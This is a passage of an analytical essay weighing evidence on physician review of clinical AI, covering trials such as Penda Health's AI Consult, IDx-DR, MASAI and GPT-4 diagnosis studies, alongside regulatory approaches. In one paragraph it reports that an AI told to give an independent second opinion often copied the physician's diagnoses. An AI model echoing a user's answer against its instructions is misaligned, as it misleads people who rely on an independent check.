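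Under a more specific proposal published by Khosla Ventures, Vinod Khosla's firm, an AI would receive FDA approval to practise medicine only after it exceeds the median physician's quality standard and has a lower error rate in each area. This evidence threshold is clear, but an error rate does not measure how much harm the errors do, and a doctor's review might still improve the decisions of an AI that beats the median physician.

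### Wachter's economy class

Robert Wachter, who heads the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, takes the opposing view in his 2026 book *A Giant Leap*. According to Emanuel and his co-authors, he argues that AI-aided physicians will provide the highest tier of care and that AI-only care will be medicine's "economy class".

In Tradeoffs' *We can't afford all these humans* (2026), Wachter imagines a basic level of care, like coach on an airplane, that is safe, generally effective and convenient but not very personal. AI would handle vaccinations and many chronic diseases, perhaps with a doctor available for complicated patients, and people who could afford it would pay to see a human. He expects that AI won't replace any doctors or nurses in the next five to ten years. Radiology seemed the most vulnerable specialty a decade ago, yet his hospital can't hire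 radiologists fast enough. He also says nobody really knows how to bill for care, or whom to sue, if no doctor signs the note.

The two sides disagree less than the airline comparison suggests. Wachter says people who pay more would get "maybe no greater clinical outcomes", only more personal attention. He could therefore be right about what patients will pay for even if Emanuel is right about accuracy. He also points out that many people without good insurance cannot get a doctor's appointment and end up in the emergency department. For them, AI-only care could be an improvement even if AI-aided physicians are better. Emanuel and Wachter have also co-written a licensing plan for clinical AI.

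Wachter's main reason for keeping doctors involved at first is to protect trust in the technology. He wants hospitals to begin with low-risk uses, such as software that writes up consultations, because an early disaster in a high-risk use would convince people that AI was not ready. This is a reason to give AI authority in steps, even if doctors' review makes its decisions slightly less accurate.

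### When a reviewer lowers accuracy

Simple arithmetic shows how review could do harm. Suppose an AI is right with probability *p*. A doctor reviews every decision, corrects a share *c* of the AI's errors and wrongly overrides a share *f* of its correct decisions. After review, the share of correct decisions is

*p*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *p*)*c*

Without review it was *p*, so review helps only if

(1 − *p*)*c* > *pf*

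Suppose an AI makes 1,000 decisions and gets 900 right. A reviewer who corrects 30% of the 100 errors fixes 30 decisions, but if the same reviewer wrongly overrides 5% of the correct decisions, that adds 45 errors. Accuracy falls from 90% to 88.5%. Even a low rate of wrong overrides can outweigh the corrections, because the AI makes nine correct decisions for every error.

Dividing both sides by (1 − *p*)*f* gives *c*/*f* > *p*/(1 − *p*). If the AI is right 90% of the time, the reviewer must be more than nine times as likely to correct an error as to override a correct decision. The ratio must exceed 99 at 99% accuracy and 999 at 99.9%, Emanuel's illustrative figure. Few reviewers could meet that last requirement, so this part of the essay's reasoning is sound as long as *c* and *f* stay roughly the same as the AI improves.

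They may change. Doctors who learn that an AI is nearly always right may override it less, which would lower *f*, but they might also miss more of its errors. Its remaining errors could also be easier or harder for a person to notice than the earlier ones.

The formula also leaves out how accurate the doctor is without AI. A reviewer can be much worse than the AI at the whole task and still improve its decisions by catching mistakes it misses. For example, a pharmacist who could not have diagnosed the patient may still see that the dose is ten times too high. So a study in which AI alone beats doctors alone doesn't show that review lowers accuracy. Showing that would require measuring how often reviewers correct the AI's wrong decisions and how often they overturn its right ones.

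Accuracy may also be the wrong measure if the errors that reviewers correct are more dangerous than the ones they introduce. In the example, review reduces total harm if the average corrected error would have done more than 1.5 times as much harm as the average wrong override. A doctor reviewing lisinopril renewals might easily meet that condition by stopping a few renewals for patients with dangerous potassium levels, even if the review also led to some unnecessary phone calls to healthy patients.

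### Reviewing only the uncertain decisions

A hospital can have a doctor review only the decisions the AI marks as uncertain. Suppose the AI marks 200 of its 1,000 decisions, including 60 of its 100 errors, and the reviewer corrects errors and spoils correct decisions at the same rates as before.

| Decisions reviewed | Errors corrected | Correct decisions spoiled | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
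| None | 0 | 0 | 90.0% |
| All 1,000 | 30 | 45 | 88.5% |
| The 200 uncertain ones | 18 | 7 | 91.1% |
| 200 chosen at random | 6 | 9 | 89.7% |

Reviewing only the uncertain decisions raises accuracy with a fifth of the work of reviewing them all. The AI is right on only 70% of these decisions, so the reviewer has more errors to find and fewer correct decisions to change wrongly. Review improves accuracy in any group of cases where the AI's accuracy is below *c*/(*c* + *f*), which is about 86% here. Doctors with fewer cases might also review each one more carefully, which would raise accuracy further.

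The gain disappears if the AI can't identify its doubtful decisions, as the random sample shows. Even when it can, 40 errors remain among the 800 high-confidence decisions, and no doctor sees them before they take effect. A hospital could look for these errors by reviewing a random sample of high-confidence decisions afterwards. It could also require a doctor to review decisions beforehand wherever a mistake might kill someone, regardless of the AI's confidence.

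Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard Medical School has made a similar proposal, according to *Third annual transplant AI symposium*. He would have AI read the cases it is confident about and doctors handle the rest, with AI advice shown only when the doctor is unsure. He bases this on his team's randomised study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. The AI outperformed 78% of them on one standard measure, but giving them its output did not improve their average accuracy because they gave it too little weight. The AI helped most when it was confident and the radiologist was unsure, while uncertain advice made the radiologists perform worse.

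### Evidence on people and AI together

The essay's broadest evidence on review is *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them in medicine. On average, people and AI together performed worse than the better of the two alone. The difference was −0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07), or 2.3 points on a test where individual scores have a standard deviation of 10. Combining them improved performance when people were better than the AI and reduced it when the AI was better.

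Newer studies have found similar results. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a successor to this meta-analysis, uses AI agents to find studies, extract results and update the estimate with little human involvement. Among experiments that also tested the AI alone, it estimates the loss at 0.35 standard deviations (0.18 to 0.52). *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that clinicians with a language model did not consistently outperform the model alone, though it describes the evidence as preliminary and highly uncertain.

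These averages make it unreasonable to assume that adding a doctor will help. But each human-AI team was compared with whichever did better alone, the person or the AI, so a loss does not mean the people would have done better without AI. The experiments also cover many kinds of collaboration, and consulting a chatbot is a different task from checking its finished decision.

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known trial of AI assistance in medicine. Fifty physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases, either with conventional resources alone or with GPT-4 as well. The physicians with GPT-4 had a median score of 76% and the others 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The essay's supporters can reasonably ask why physicians using GPT-4 scored so much lower than GPT-4 alone. According to *Augmentation or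 erosion?*, Goh and colleagues suggested poor prompts, attachment to a first impression and rejection of correct suggestions, but tested none of these explanations. Some physicians may never have got GPT-4 to produce the answers it gave on its own, in which case they could not have overridden them.

A later trial suggests that the way doctors and AI work together explains part of the gap. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford-led study of 70 physicians, used the same cases and scoring with a version of GPT-4 customised for collaboration. The physician and the AI each analysed the case, and the AI then set out where they agreed and disagreed and criticised both sets of diagnoses.

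| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians with conventional resources | 75% |
| Physicians who gave their own answer before seeing the AI's | 82% |
| Physicians who saw the AI's answer first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The abstract gives 90% for AI alone rather than 87%, but the difference from the physicians using AI was not statistically significant with either figure. These physicians scored only 2 to 5 points below the AI's 87%, while those in the earlier trial had scored 16 points below the AI. More experience with generative AI may also have helped, since only 8% of these physicians had never used it, compared with 32% in the earlier trial. They still didn't outperform the AI, so the trial gives no evidence that they improved on its accuracy. It does show that involving doctors doesn't have to reduce accuracy by much, at least on these six cases.

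The trial also found that an AI asked for a second opinion sometimes copied the physician, even though the researchers had told it to analyse each case independently. In a sample of cases where the physician had answered first, the AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI went first. A hospital that wants two independent opinions should probably keep the physician's answer from the AI until the AI has given its own.

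AI has also helped doctors with treatment decisions. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 physicians decided how to manage patients in five written cases. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* reports that physicians with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those without it (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 10.2) and spent about two minutes longer on each case. The newer o1-preview later scored far higher on the same cases in the study by Brodeur and colleagues. No doctor reviewed its answers, so the result doesn't show whether review would have improved them.

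All three trials used written cases, which may hide one of the main reasons for having a doctor. A reader's comment below Prasad's post points out that an expert has already checked the facts in such cases, so the physician has no false information to correct. Real records contain old diagnoses copied from note to note for years, and a doctor can ask the patient whether they are true. This could make *c* higher in a clinic than in any of these trials, though a rushed doctor might not ask. The cardiologist Eric Topol objected more broadly that AI's superiority "remains unproven" without studies in real-world medicine.

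### The trial in Kenya

The largest real-world test in this dispute took place at Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Its staff use AI Consult, which *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025) describes as a safety net. The tool runs in the background while a clinician fills in the patient's record. At important points such as diagnosis and treatment, it shows green if it has found no problem, yellow for a minor problem and red for a critical one. The clinician can accept, change or ignore its advice.

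Michigan Public (2026) reports the case of a child with a heart murmur. The clinician, Njeri, says that without the tool she would have missed the problem and sent him home. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis and started treatment.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial of AI Consult, a tool that used GPT-4o, in 16 Kenyan clinics. An earlier study of about 40,000 visits had linked an almost identical tool to fewer diagnostic and treatment errors. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients in 2025 and randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult. Clinical officers have a three-year diploma and provide much of Kenya's primary care, but they are not physicians, the group the *JAMA* essay discusses.

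The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included unresolved symptoms that brought the patient back, emergency care and missed diagnoses. It occurred in 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and between officers, the estimate favoured the AI group, but the difference was not statistically significant, with a likely range from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to 1 more. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a halving of failures, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. Officers with AI wrote better notes, diagnoses and treatment plans.

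In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji argues that the trial shows a better process need not produce a better outcome. Supporters of the essay could draw a different conclusion, because the officers often did not take the AI's advice. An expert panel examined 1,000 red alerts and judged the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918, neutral in 40, and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 42. The officers followed it fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel considered 716 of their responses clinically unjustified.

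The officers rejected at least 150 of the 918 good pieces of advice, even if the 232 they rejected included all 82 that were neutral or worse. That is 16%, over three times the 5% in the worked example. But this is only a rough guide to *f*, because an officer can reject good advice and still treat the patient adequately. Disagreement was also more likely than usual, because red alerts meant the AI had found a serious problem with the officer's work.

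The trial can't show whether the officers failed to use good advice from the AI or whether better advice makes little difference to most patients within two weeks. Since 60% of the patients had a fever or an infection, many would probably have recovered under either plan. Distinguishing these explanations would require a third group of patients treated on the AI's advice without an officer's veto, which few ethics committees would have approved for GPT-4o. It would be more practical for hospitals to start by recording every override and having experts decide later which answer was right, without knowing which came from the AI.

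### Automation bias and deskilling

Reviewers can fail by trusting the AI too little, as the radiologists did, or by trusting it too much. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's recommendation and disregard contrary evidence from other sources. It lowers *c*, because the reviewer approves errors that a more sceptical doctor would have caught. A doctor who approves everything leaves accuracy unchanged, while the hospital pays for the review and patients wrongly believe that someone has checked.

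In the trial by Everett and colleagues, AI advice had a clearly good net effect but also made some decisions worse. Physicians who answered first and then consulted the AI improved their final diagnosis or next steps in 52 cases and made them worse in 12.

The legal scholar Nicholson Price expects automation bias to persist in high-pressure situations even as medical schools teach more about AI (*Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI*, The Regulatory Review, 2026). He adds that rushed clinicians, especially in poorly funded hospitals, have little time for careful oversight. Doctors can also have an incentive to agree with the AI. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) describes an endocrinologist who thinks a thyroid nodule is a harmless cyst when an AI flags it as probably cancerous. Accepting the AI's answer may lead to an unnecessary biopsy, but rejecting it means writing a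 justification, reassuring the patient and risking that the AI was right. Even a confident doctor might therefore order the biopsy.

Deskilling would weaken review more slowly. The main evidence is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025), which compared colonoscopies that experienced doctors performed without AI before and after four Polish centres introduced AI to help find polyps. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

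The fall is large enough to worry about, since a missed adenoma can become a cancer years later. But the study did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, and the patients before and after were different people, so something else that changed at the centres, such as the workload, might explain some of the fall. The study covered only a few months and doesn't show whether the doctors later recovered their skill with practice or lost more of it. The result also may not apply to reasoning such as working out why someone is short of breath, which is quite different from spotting a polyp on a moving image.

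The essay treats deskilling as a reason to expect AI's advantage over doctors to grow. Deskilling is also a reason to be careful about giving AI authority, because doctors who no longer practise a task may be unable to resume it when the AI fails. Emanuel accepts part of this, telling Southwick that hospitals will need doctors who can work without AI during power cuts and cyberattacks. Hospitals would also need such doctors if a regulator withdrew an AI's permission after a run of serious errors. Keeping those skills might mean having doctors handle some cases unaided, even if the AI would do slightly better.

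### What physicians say they want

Physicians strongly disagree with the essay. EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions* describes a 2026 survey by Sermo, an online network for doctors. No respondents said that AI should manage routine clinical decisions without a physician's oversight, and 99% wanted physicians to keep final authority over AI-assisted recommendations. John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, expressed a similar view in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, asking whether anyone with chest pain would really want a language model to treat them in an emergency department.

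EMARKETER doesn't report how many physicians responded or how Sermo recruited them, so the percentages are hard to generalise. If 100 physicians answered and none supported unsupervised AI, support among all physicians could still be about 3%, even if the sample were random. Members of an online network may also differ from other doctors, and all doctors have a professional stake in the answer. Still, the 99% would probably remain a majority in a better sample.

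Physicians can oppose unsupervised AI and still value AI in general. In another 2026 survey, reported in AuntMinnie's *Physicians mixed on patient use of AI to interpret radiology results*, more than three quarters of physicians said that AI improves their ability to care for patients, while 88% were concerned about losing skills. Neither survey can show whether review makes care safer, but doctors' attitudes may affect how they review AI decisions. According to Medical Economics, about 75% of studies on the subject found that people distrust and override algorithms even after learning that the algorithms are more accurate, and this tendency was strongest among highly trained experts.

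## Eye and breast screening: narrow tasks already passed to AI

By the time of the Sermo survey, clinics in the United States had been allowed for eight years to use software that examines diabetic patients' retinas without a doctor having to look at the images. Sweden has tested a smaller transfer of authority in breast screening, where AI decides which mammograms need a second radiologist. In both cases, researchers set the passing result before testing the system on patients in ordinary clinics.

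### What IDx-DR decides

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina caused by diabetes. Doctors can treat it best if they find it early, but fewer than half of US patients with diabetes have eye examinations as often as guidelines recommend. IDx-DR, which its maker Digital Diagnostics now sells as LumineticsCore, lets primary care offices do the test. A staff member takes two photographs of each eye, and the software checks whether the images are good enough. According to the American Academy of Ophthalmology (2018), it then reports either that the patient has more than mild retinopathy and should see an eye specialist, or that the result is negative and the patient should return in 12 months.

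IDx-DR is autonomous for one finding. It doesn't choose a treatment, and under its label, physicians should review the result and advise the patient about any referral. But a primary care doctor who rarely examines retinas can do little to check the result, so in practice the software has authority over the finding.

### Thresholds fixed before the trial

Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, report the study on which the FDA based much of its decision. In 2017, they enrolled 900 adults with diabetes but no previous diagnosis of retinopathy at 10 US primary care practices, excluding anyone with lasting vision loss, blurred vision or floaters. The staff who took the photographs had never photographed an eye before and received four hours of training.

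For the reference standard, professional photographers took wider and more detailed images with another camera. Three readers at a specialist centre in Wisconsin graded them by majority vote, without seeing the AI's results. The company Abràmoff founded, then called IDx, paid for the study. An outside contractor locked the system beforehand and withheld the results until the end, to keep the company from adjusting the software to make it pass.

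The targets were a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 82.5%. The table shows the 819 patients who had both an AI result and a reference grade.

| | AI flagged | AI cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than mild retinopathy | 173 | 25 | 198 |
| Mild or no retinopathy | 65 | 556 | 621 |

After statistical adjustment, sensitivity was 87.2% (95% confidence interval 81.8 to 91.2) and specificity was 90.7% (88.3 to 92.7). Abràmoff and colleagues describe both targets as "superiority endpoints" that the system exceeded. A superiority test normally requires the whole confidence interval to be better than the comparator, but the interval for sensitivity extends below the 85% target. The formal test was easier to pass because the trial only had to rule out a sensitivity below 75% and a specificity below 77.5%, which it did comfortably. The trial therefore showed that sensitivity was very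 probably above 80%, but not that it was above 85%.

The missed cases were mostly less dangerous. The software flagged all 16 patients with proliferative retinopathy, the most advanced form, and 37 of the 38 whose photographs showed sight-threatening disease. Adding retinal scans that measure swelling raised the number of patients identified with sight-threatening disease to 51, and the software had flagged 47 of them.

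This trial did not compare the AI with physicians. Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists examining the eye directly found 33%, 34% and 73% of the cases that the same grading scale identified. Those studies had different patients, so they offer only weak evidence that IDx-DR outperforms the median ophthalmologist. The FDA did not require such a comparison, and gave IDx-DR authority because it met a fixed standard for screening that many patients were not getting.

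People chose that standard, and according to the paper, the targets reflected expected enrolment as well as regulatory requirements, so they were not purely a judgement about acceptable harm. A rival eye test cleared in 2022 had targets of more than 82% sensitivity and more than 87% specificity, according to Innolitics' *AEYE-DS*. If 1,000 patients took each test and 240 of them had the disease, about the same share as in the IDx-DR trial, a system that only just met IDx-DR's targets would miss 36 cases and refer 133 people unnecessarily. One that only just met the rival's targets would miss 43 cases and refer 99 people unnecessarily. The rival's targets therefore allow seven more missed cases in exchange for 34 fewer unnecessary referrals. In practice, the rival exceeded its targets, with a sensitivity of 93% and a specificity of 91%.

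### The FDA's decision and the unreadable images

The FDA authorised IDx-DR on 11 April 2018, three months after the company applied. Abràmoff and colleagues describe it as the first autonomous diagnostic AI the agency authorised in any field of medicine. The decision, reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, depends heavily on the harm each kind of error does. Retinopathy usually progresses slowly, so a later screening may catch a case the software misses. A false alarm sends the patient to an eye specialist, whom people with diabetes should see every year anyway. The FDA also required a training programme, warnings on the label and a protocol for deciding which software changes need a new review.

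The FDA expected annual eye examinations to catch some of the missed cases, but the main reason for the device is that many patients don't have these examinations. A negative result might even make a patient less likely to have one. Skipping the examination could also leave other diseases undetected, such as glaucoma, which IDx-DR does not look for. In the trial, it did not flag six patients with an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, and Abràmoff and colleagues estimate that about two of the six had the disease. According to the label, patients should have a separate glaucoma check.

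The software also gives no result for some patients. Of 852 patients with a reference grade, 33 had images it could not use even after repeated attempts and drops to widen the pupils. Ten of them had more than mild retinopathy. Under the label, clinics should immediately retest such patients or refer them to an eye specialist. If a clinic referred all 33, 183 of the 208 patients with more than mild retinopathy (88%) would reach a specialist. If it treated "no result" as a negative result, only 173 (83%) would. The instruction for unreadable images therefore affects safety as much as a sizeable change in the software's accuracy would.

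### Who pays when the software is wrong

Digital Diagnostics "assumes liability for the performance of its AI algorithms", according to its brochure. Abràmoff told the AMA that doctors are rightly liable for their own decisions, but that a primary care doctor who uses the test has outsourced the decision to the AI, so the AI's creator should be liable. The AMA has since adopted the same position.

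This promise gives the company a financial reason to keep the software accurate and removes one of a doctor's reasons for refusing to use it. It covers the algorithm's performance, so a clinic that fails to pass on a referral would presumably still be responsible. Other makers have generally not made the same promise, and *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* (2026) calls the arrangement "innovative but exceptional".

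### IDx-DR after the trial

Permission did not lead to rapid adoption. US clinics have had a billing code for autonomous eye screening since 2021, but *Artificial Intelligence in Diabetic Retinopathy and Diabetic Macular Edema* (2025) reports that fewer than 5% of diabetic patients had any AI-based screening between 2019 and 2023. The maker says more than 1,000 clinics have installed its system. But autonomous screening can get more patients examined where clinics use it. *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* (Wolf, Channa and colleagues, 2024) reports this result from a randomised trial of young people with diabetes, though Abràmoff was one of the researchers.

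A German study, *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR* (Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues, 2026), tested the system on 875 patients at a diabetes hospital. Only 555 (63.4%) received a result. The software could not analyse the images of another 228, and staff could not obtain a full set from the remaining 92. The researchers did not widen anyone's pupils or retake photographs that the software had rejected. In the American trial, nearly a quarter of patients had needed drops to widen their pupils. The difference in procedure probably explains much of why a smaller share of the German patients received a result, although they were also in hospital and some already had severe eye disease.

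Patients who got no result were in their early sixties on average, compared with 46 for those who got one. A clinic that copied this procedure would send many of its older patients to a specialist or leave them unexamined. An autonomous test can also depend on the skill of the person operating the camera, which can fade without practice. The software rejected 46.9% of the image sets on a medical student's first day and none by the fourth, but 18.8% after a break of more than six months.

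When the software did give a grade, it matched an ophthalmologist's examination in 54.2% of patients, overestimated the severity in 41.0% and underestimated it in 4.8%. Some of the apparent overestimates may be disease that the ophthalmologist missed. But ophthalmologists who graded the same photographs also rated the disease as less severe than the software did in 43.6% of cases, so missed disease can't be the whole explanation. Hunfeld and colleagues point out that overestimation does not endanger the patient. However, it does use up specialist appointments that the system was meant to save for people who need them. The German version had four grades, so some overestimates, such as calling a healthy retina mildly diseased, would not have led to a referral.

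### MASAI: which mammograms need a second reader

European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every screening mammogram, which finds more cancers than a single reading but takes nearly twice the work. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) tested whether AI could identify the women who need both readers (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023, *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*). After each mammogram, a computer randomly assigned the woman to standard double reading or to the AI group. In the AI group, software called Transpara scored the images from 1 to 10 for the risk of cancer. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. If the software produced no score, the woman had standard double reading.

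The AI replaced part of the second reading, but a radiologist still looked at every mammogram and decided whether to call the woman back. The AI had authority over how much human attention each woman's images received. It also influenced how radiologists read the images, because they could see the risk score and, for the riskier images, marks around suspicious areas. Lång and colleagues deliberately provided this information because they expected radiologists who knew the risk to look harder at high-risk images and raise fewer false alarms on low-risk ones. The trial therefore can't show how well either the AI or a single radiologist would have done alone.

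The researchers planned a safety check after 80,000 women. They could have stopped the trial if AI-supported screening found only 3 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with the 5 they expected from double reading. This threshold for withdrawing the AI's authority was fairly loose, since detection could have fallen by more than a third without reaching it. Screening found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.1 in the control group.

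The full trial randomly assigned 105,934 women. The results in the table come from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) and *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). Interval cancer counts are calculated from the published rates.

| | AI-supported reading | Double reading without AI |
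|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women called back | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

An interval cancer is a cancer that doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next screening, or within two years if no further screening is due. Interval cancers tend to have a worse prognosis than those found at screening, so counting them is a better test of whether screening misses important cancers than counting the cancers it finds.

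With AI, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 76 more cancers, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the extra cancers would apparently not have caused symptoms within two years. Finding them early may still save lives, or some may be overdiagnosed, meaning they would never have harmed the woman. Of the 76, 23 were in situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue and sometimes never do. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* (2026), an expert panel's position paper, argues that the benefit is real because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. That is reasonable, but later screening rounds would provide stronger evidence, because fewer dangerous cancers should turn up in them if AI finds those cancers earlier. The higher sensitivity doesn't settle the question, because detecting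 an overdiagnosed cancer also raises sensitivity.

### One margin worked through

The main test in MASAI was whether AI-supported screening was non-inferior to double reading on interval cancers. The researchers decided beforehand that it could have a rate of interval cancers at most 20% higher, which is a ratio of 1.20. The observed ratio was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The whole interval lies below 1.20, so AI-supported screening was non-inferior. The interval also includes 1, so the trial did not show superiority. The data are compatible with anything from a 35% fall in interval cancers to an 18% rise.

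With double reading, 1.76 women per 1,000 had an interval cancer. The margin allowed up to 2.11 with AI, or about 35 more women in every 100,000 screened. The best estimate is that AI led to 21 fewer per 100,000, but the confidence interval extends to about 32 more. With a margin of 15%, or 26 more per 100,000, the same data would have failed the test.

Statistics can show how many women a trial needs to test a given margin, but not how many additional interval cancers are acceptable. Lång and colleagues say they chose 20% by considering interval cancers together with the radiologists' workload. For every 100,000 women, the AI saved about 92,000 readings, which at their assumed rate of 50 an hour is 1,840 hours, or roughly one radiologist's working year. The margin therefore implies that a risk of up to 35 more interval cancers was acceptable in exchange for saving a year of a radiologist's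 time. A region that can't hire enough radiologists, and might otherwise have to screen women less often, could reasonably accept that, while a region with plenty of them might prefer a stricter margin.

A margin's percentage alone is a poor guide to how strict it is. MASAI's relative margin of 20% allowed about one additional interval cancer for every 2,800 women. *Annual versus less frequent mammographic surveillance*, a British trial in women who had already had surgery for breast cancer, used an absolute margin of 3% for survival, which would allow up to 30 more deaths from breast cancer per 1,000 women. Both margins may be defensible, because the British women faced a much higher risk to begin with.

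### How much further breast screening could go

The interim results suggest that AI could next clear most women by itself. Among 30,464 women with scores of 1 to 7, radiologists found only six cancers, about one for every 5,000 mammograms. If nobody had read those images, the radiologists' remaining work would have fallen by about two thirds, and screening would have missed at least some of the six. MASAI didn't test that arrangement, and Lång and colleagues defend the radiologist's final decision partly because the law on AI as a sole reader is unsettled. Their results also come from a single centre with mostly experienced radiologists, one AI system and one make of mammography machine.

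Other programmes have used AI differently. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (2026) describes ScreenTrustCAD, a study in which two radiologists read every mammogram without seeing the AI's result. A high enough AI score sent the images to a joint discussion, even if neither radiologist had flagged them. This is safer for a new system because the AI can only add to human review, but it doesn't relieve a shortage of radiologists. Several Swedish and Danish programmes already use AI, largely because of such shortages, according to ScienceBlog's *AI catches more breast cancers and cuts radiologist workload by nearly half*.

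### Why general medicine is harder

Both systems answer one question about one kind of image. In much of general medicine, the clinician has to combine unstructured information into a diagnosis and a plan, which is why *Augmentation or erosion?* treats this work separately from screening. Even if the work were divided into narrow tasks, each given to an AI that had passed its own trial, someone would still have to decide which task a patient needs. In the IDx-DR trial, the entry rules did this by admitting only people with known diabetes and excluding those with symptoms such as blurred vision. A patient who comes to a clinic with a headache has not been sorted in this way, and the sorting may be the hardest part of the diagnosis.

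The screening trials could also check answers reliably. IDx-DR had three expert graders with better images, and MASAI had biopsies and two years of follow-up. In the emergency department study, the two doctors scoring the diagnoses often disagreed. Treatment decisions are often even harder to check, because nobody finds out what would have happened to the same patient on the other drug. Without a dependable reference standard, a regulator can't be confident about who has reached an 85% threshold.

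When the software fails or is unsure, both screening systems pass the patient to someone who can take over, and the patient can usually wait. The same approach lets an AI called ChestLink report normal chest X-rays in the European Union while radiologists report the rest, as *Autonomous AI systems in the face of liability, regulations and costs* (2023) describes. An AI in general practice could also refer difficult patients to a doctor, but it would save little work if it referred most patients, and some, such as those having a heart attack, can't wait 12 months for another screening.

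Some routine decisions are more like screening than open-ended diagnosis. Renewing lisinopril for a patient with steady blood pressure, for example, is close to a yes-or-no question, and a doctor can take any case the AI declines. The comparison is weakest on the reference standard, because no reading centre grades renewals. A trial would have to identify mistaken renewals from blinded experts' judgements of each decision, along with later potassium results and hospital admissions.

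## Staged drug approval and pre-agreed software updates: medicine's existing adaptive rules

The FDA authorised IDx-DR after its trial had finished. For serious diseases, it often approves drugs earlier, while the trials that could show whether patients live longer are still running. It has done this since 1992, which has produced a long record of how well it withdraws approval when those trials are late or fail. Under a newer arrangement for medical software, the FDA and a manufacturer agree in advance which updates can go ahead without another review.

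### Adaptive licensing

Drug licensing has traditionally been a yes-or-no decision. Patients can usually get a drug only in a trial until it is licensed, after which any doctor can prescribe it. In *Adaptive licensing* (2012), Hans-Georg Eichler of the European Medicines Agency (EMA) and colleagues discussed replacing this decision with a series of smaller ones. A regulator would first license a drug for a limited group, typically patients with few other options, often based on smaller studies. It would then widen or narrow the licence as results arrived, following a plan made before the first approval.

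*From adaptive licensing to adaptive pathways* (Eichler, Baird and colleagues, 2015) argues that regulators used to need strong evidence at the start because they had little power over a drug once it was on sale. With patient registries, electronic records and stronger powers after approval, they can rely more on monitoring. Waiting also harms patients, because each year more of them die or become too ill to benefit, whether the disease progresses quickly or slowly. Expected benefits would still have to exceed expected risks at every step, but the regulator would accept more uncertainty about both.

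The EMA tried the idea in a pilot that began in 2014. Companies submitted 62 drug development programmes. The agency chose 18 for detailed meetings, and seven reached formal advice, according to EMA's *Adaptive pathways*. The pilot ended before the agency had authorised any of these drugs, so it could show that companies and regulators can agree on a plan, but not that a regulator would narrow a licence if the results were disappointing.

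Critics doubted that the later evidence would be good enough. Germany's institute for assessing treatments complained that neither the EMA nor the industry had a plan for using data from everyday care (Medical Xpress, *Adaptive pathways*, 2016). *“Adaptive pathways” to drug authorisation* (Davis, Lexchin and colleagues, 2016) points out that nearly half of the drugs that succeed in mid-stage trials fail in the large trials that follow, mostly because they are unsafe or don't work. Approving drugs after the mid-stage trials would therefore be a mistake nearly half the time. Supporters could reply that drugs chosen for exceptional early results might fail less often, but the pilot provided no evidence of this.

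Davis and colleagues also give an example of how long the later evidence can take. In 2014, the EMA approved bedaquiline, a drug for resistant tuberculosis, even though trial data suggested a fivefold increase in the risk of death. It asked for a study of the drug's long-term effect on mortality but didn't require the results until 2022.

### Accelerated approval in the United States

The American version of staged approval is called accelerated approval. The FDA can approve a drug for a serious disease because it improves a surrogate endpoint, a measurement such as tumour size that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The company must then run a confirmatory trial to test whether patients live longer or feel better.

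*Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, a report by the US health department's inspector general, covers the 278 accelerated approvals from 1992 to 2021. Confirmatory trials were still incomplete for 104 of them, and 35 of those had at least one trial past its original completion date. Four had trials between 5 and nearly 12 years late. Companies had completed the trials for another 139 approvals, in 48 months on average, according to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. The remaining 35 approvals had been withdrawn.

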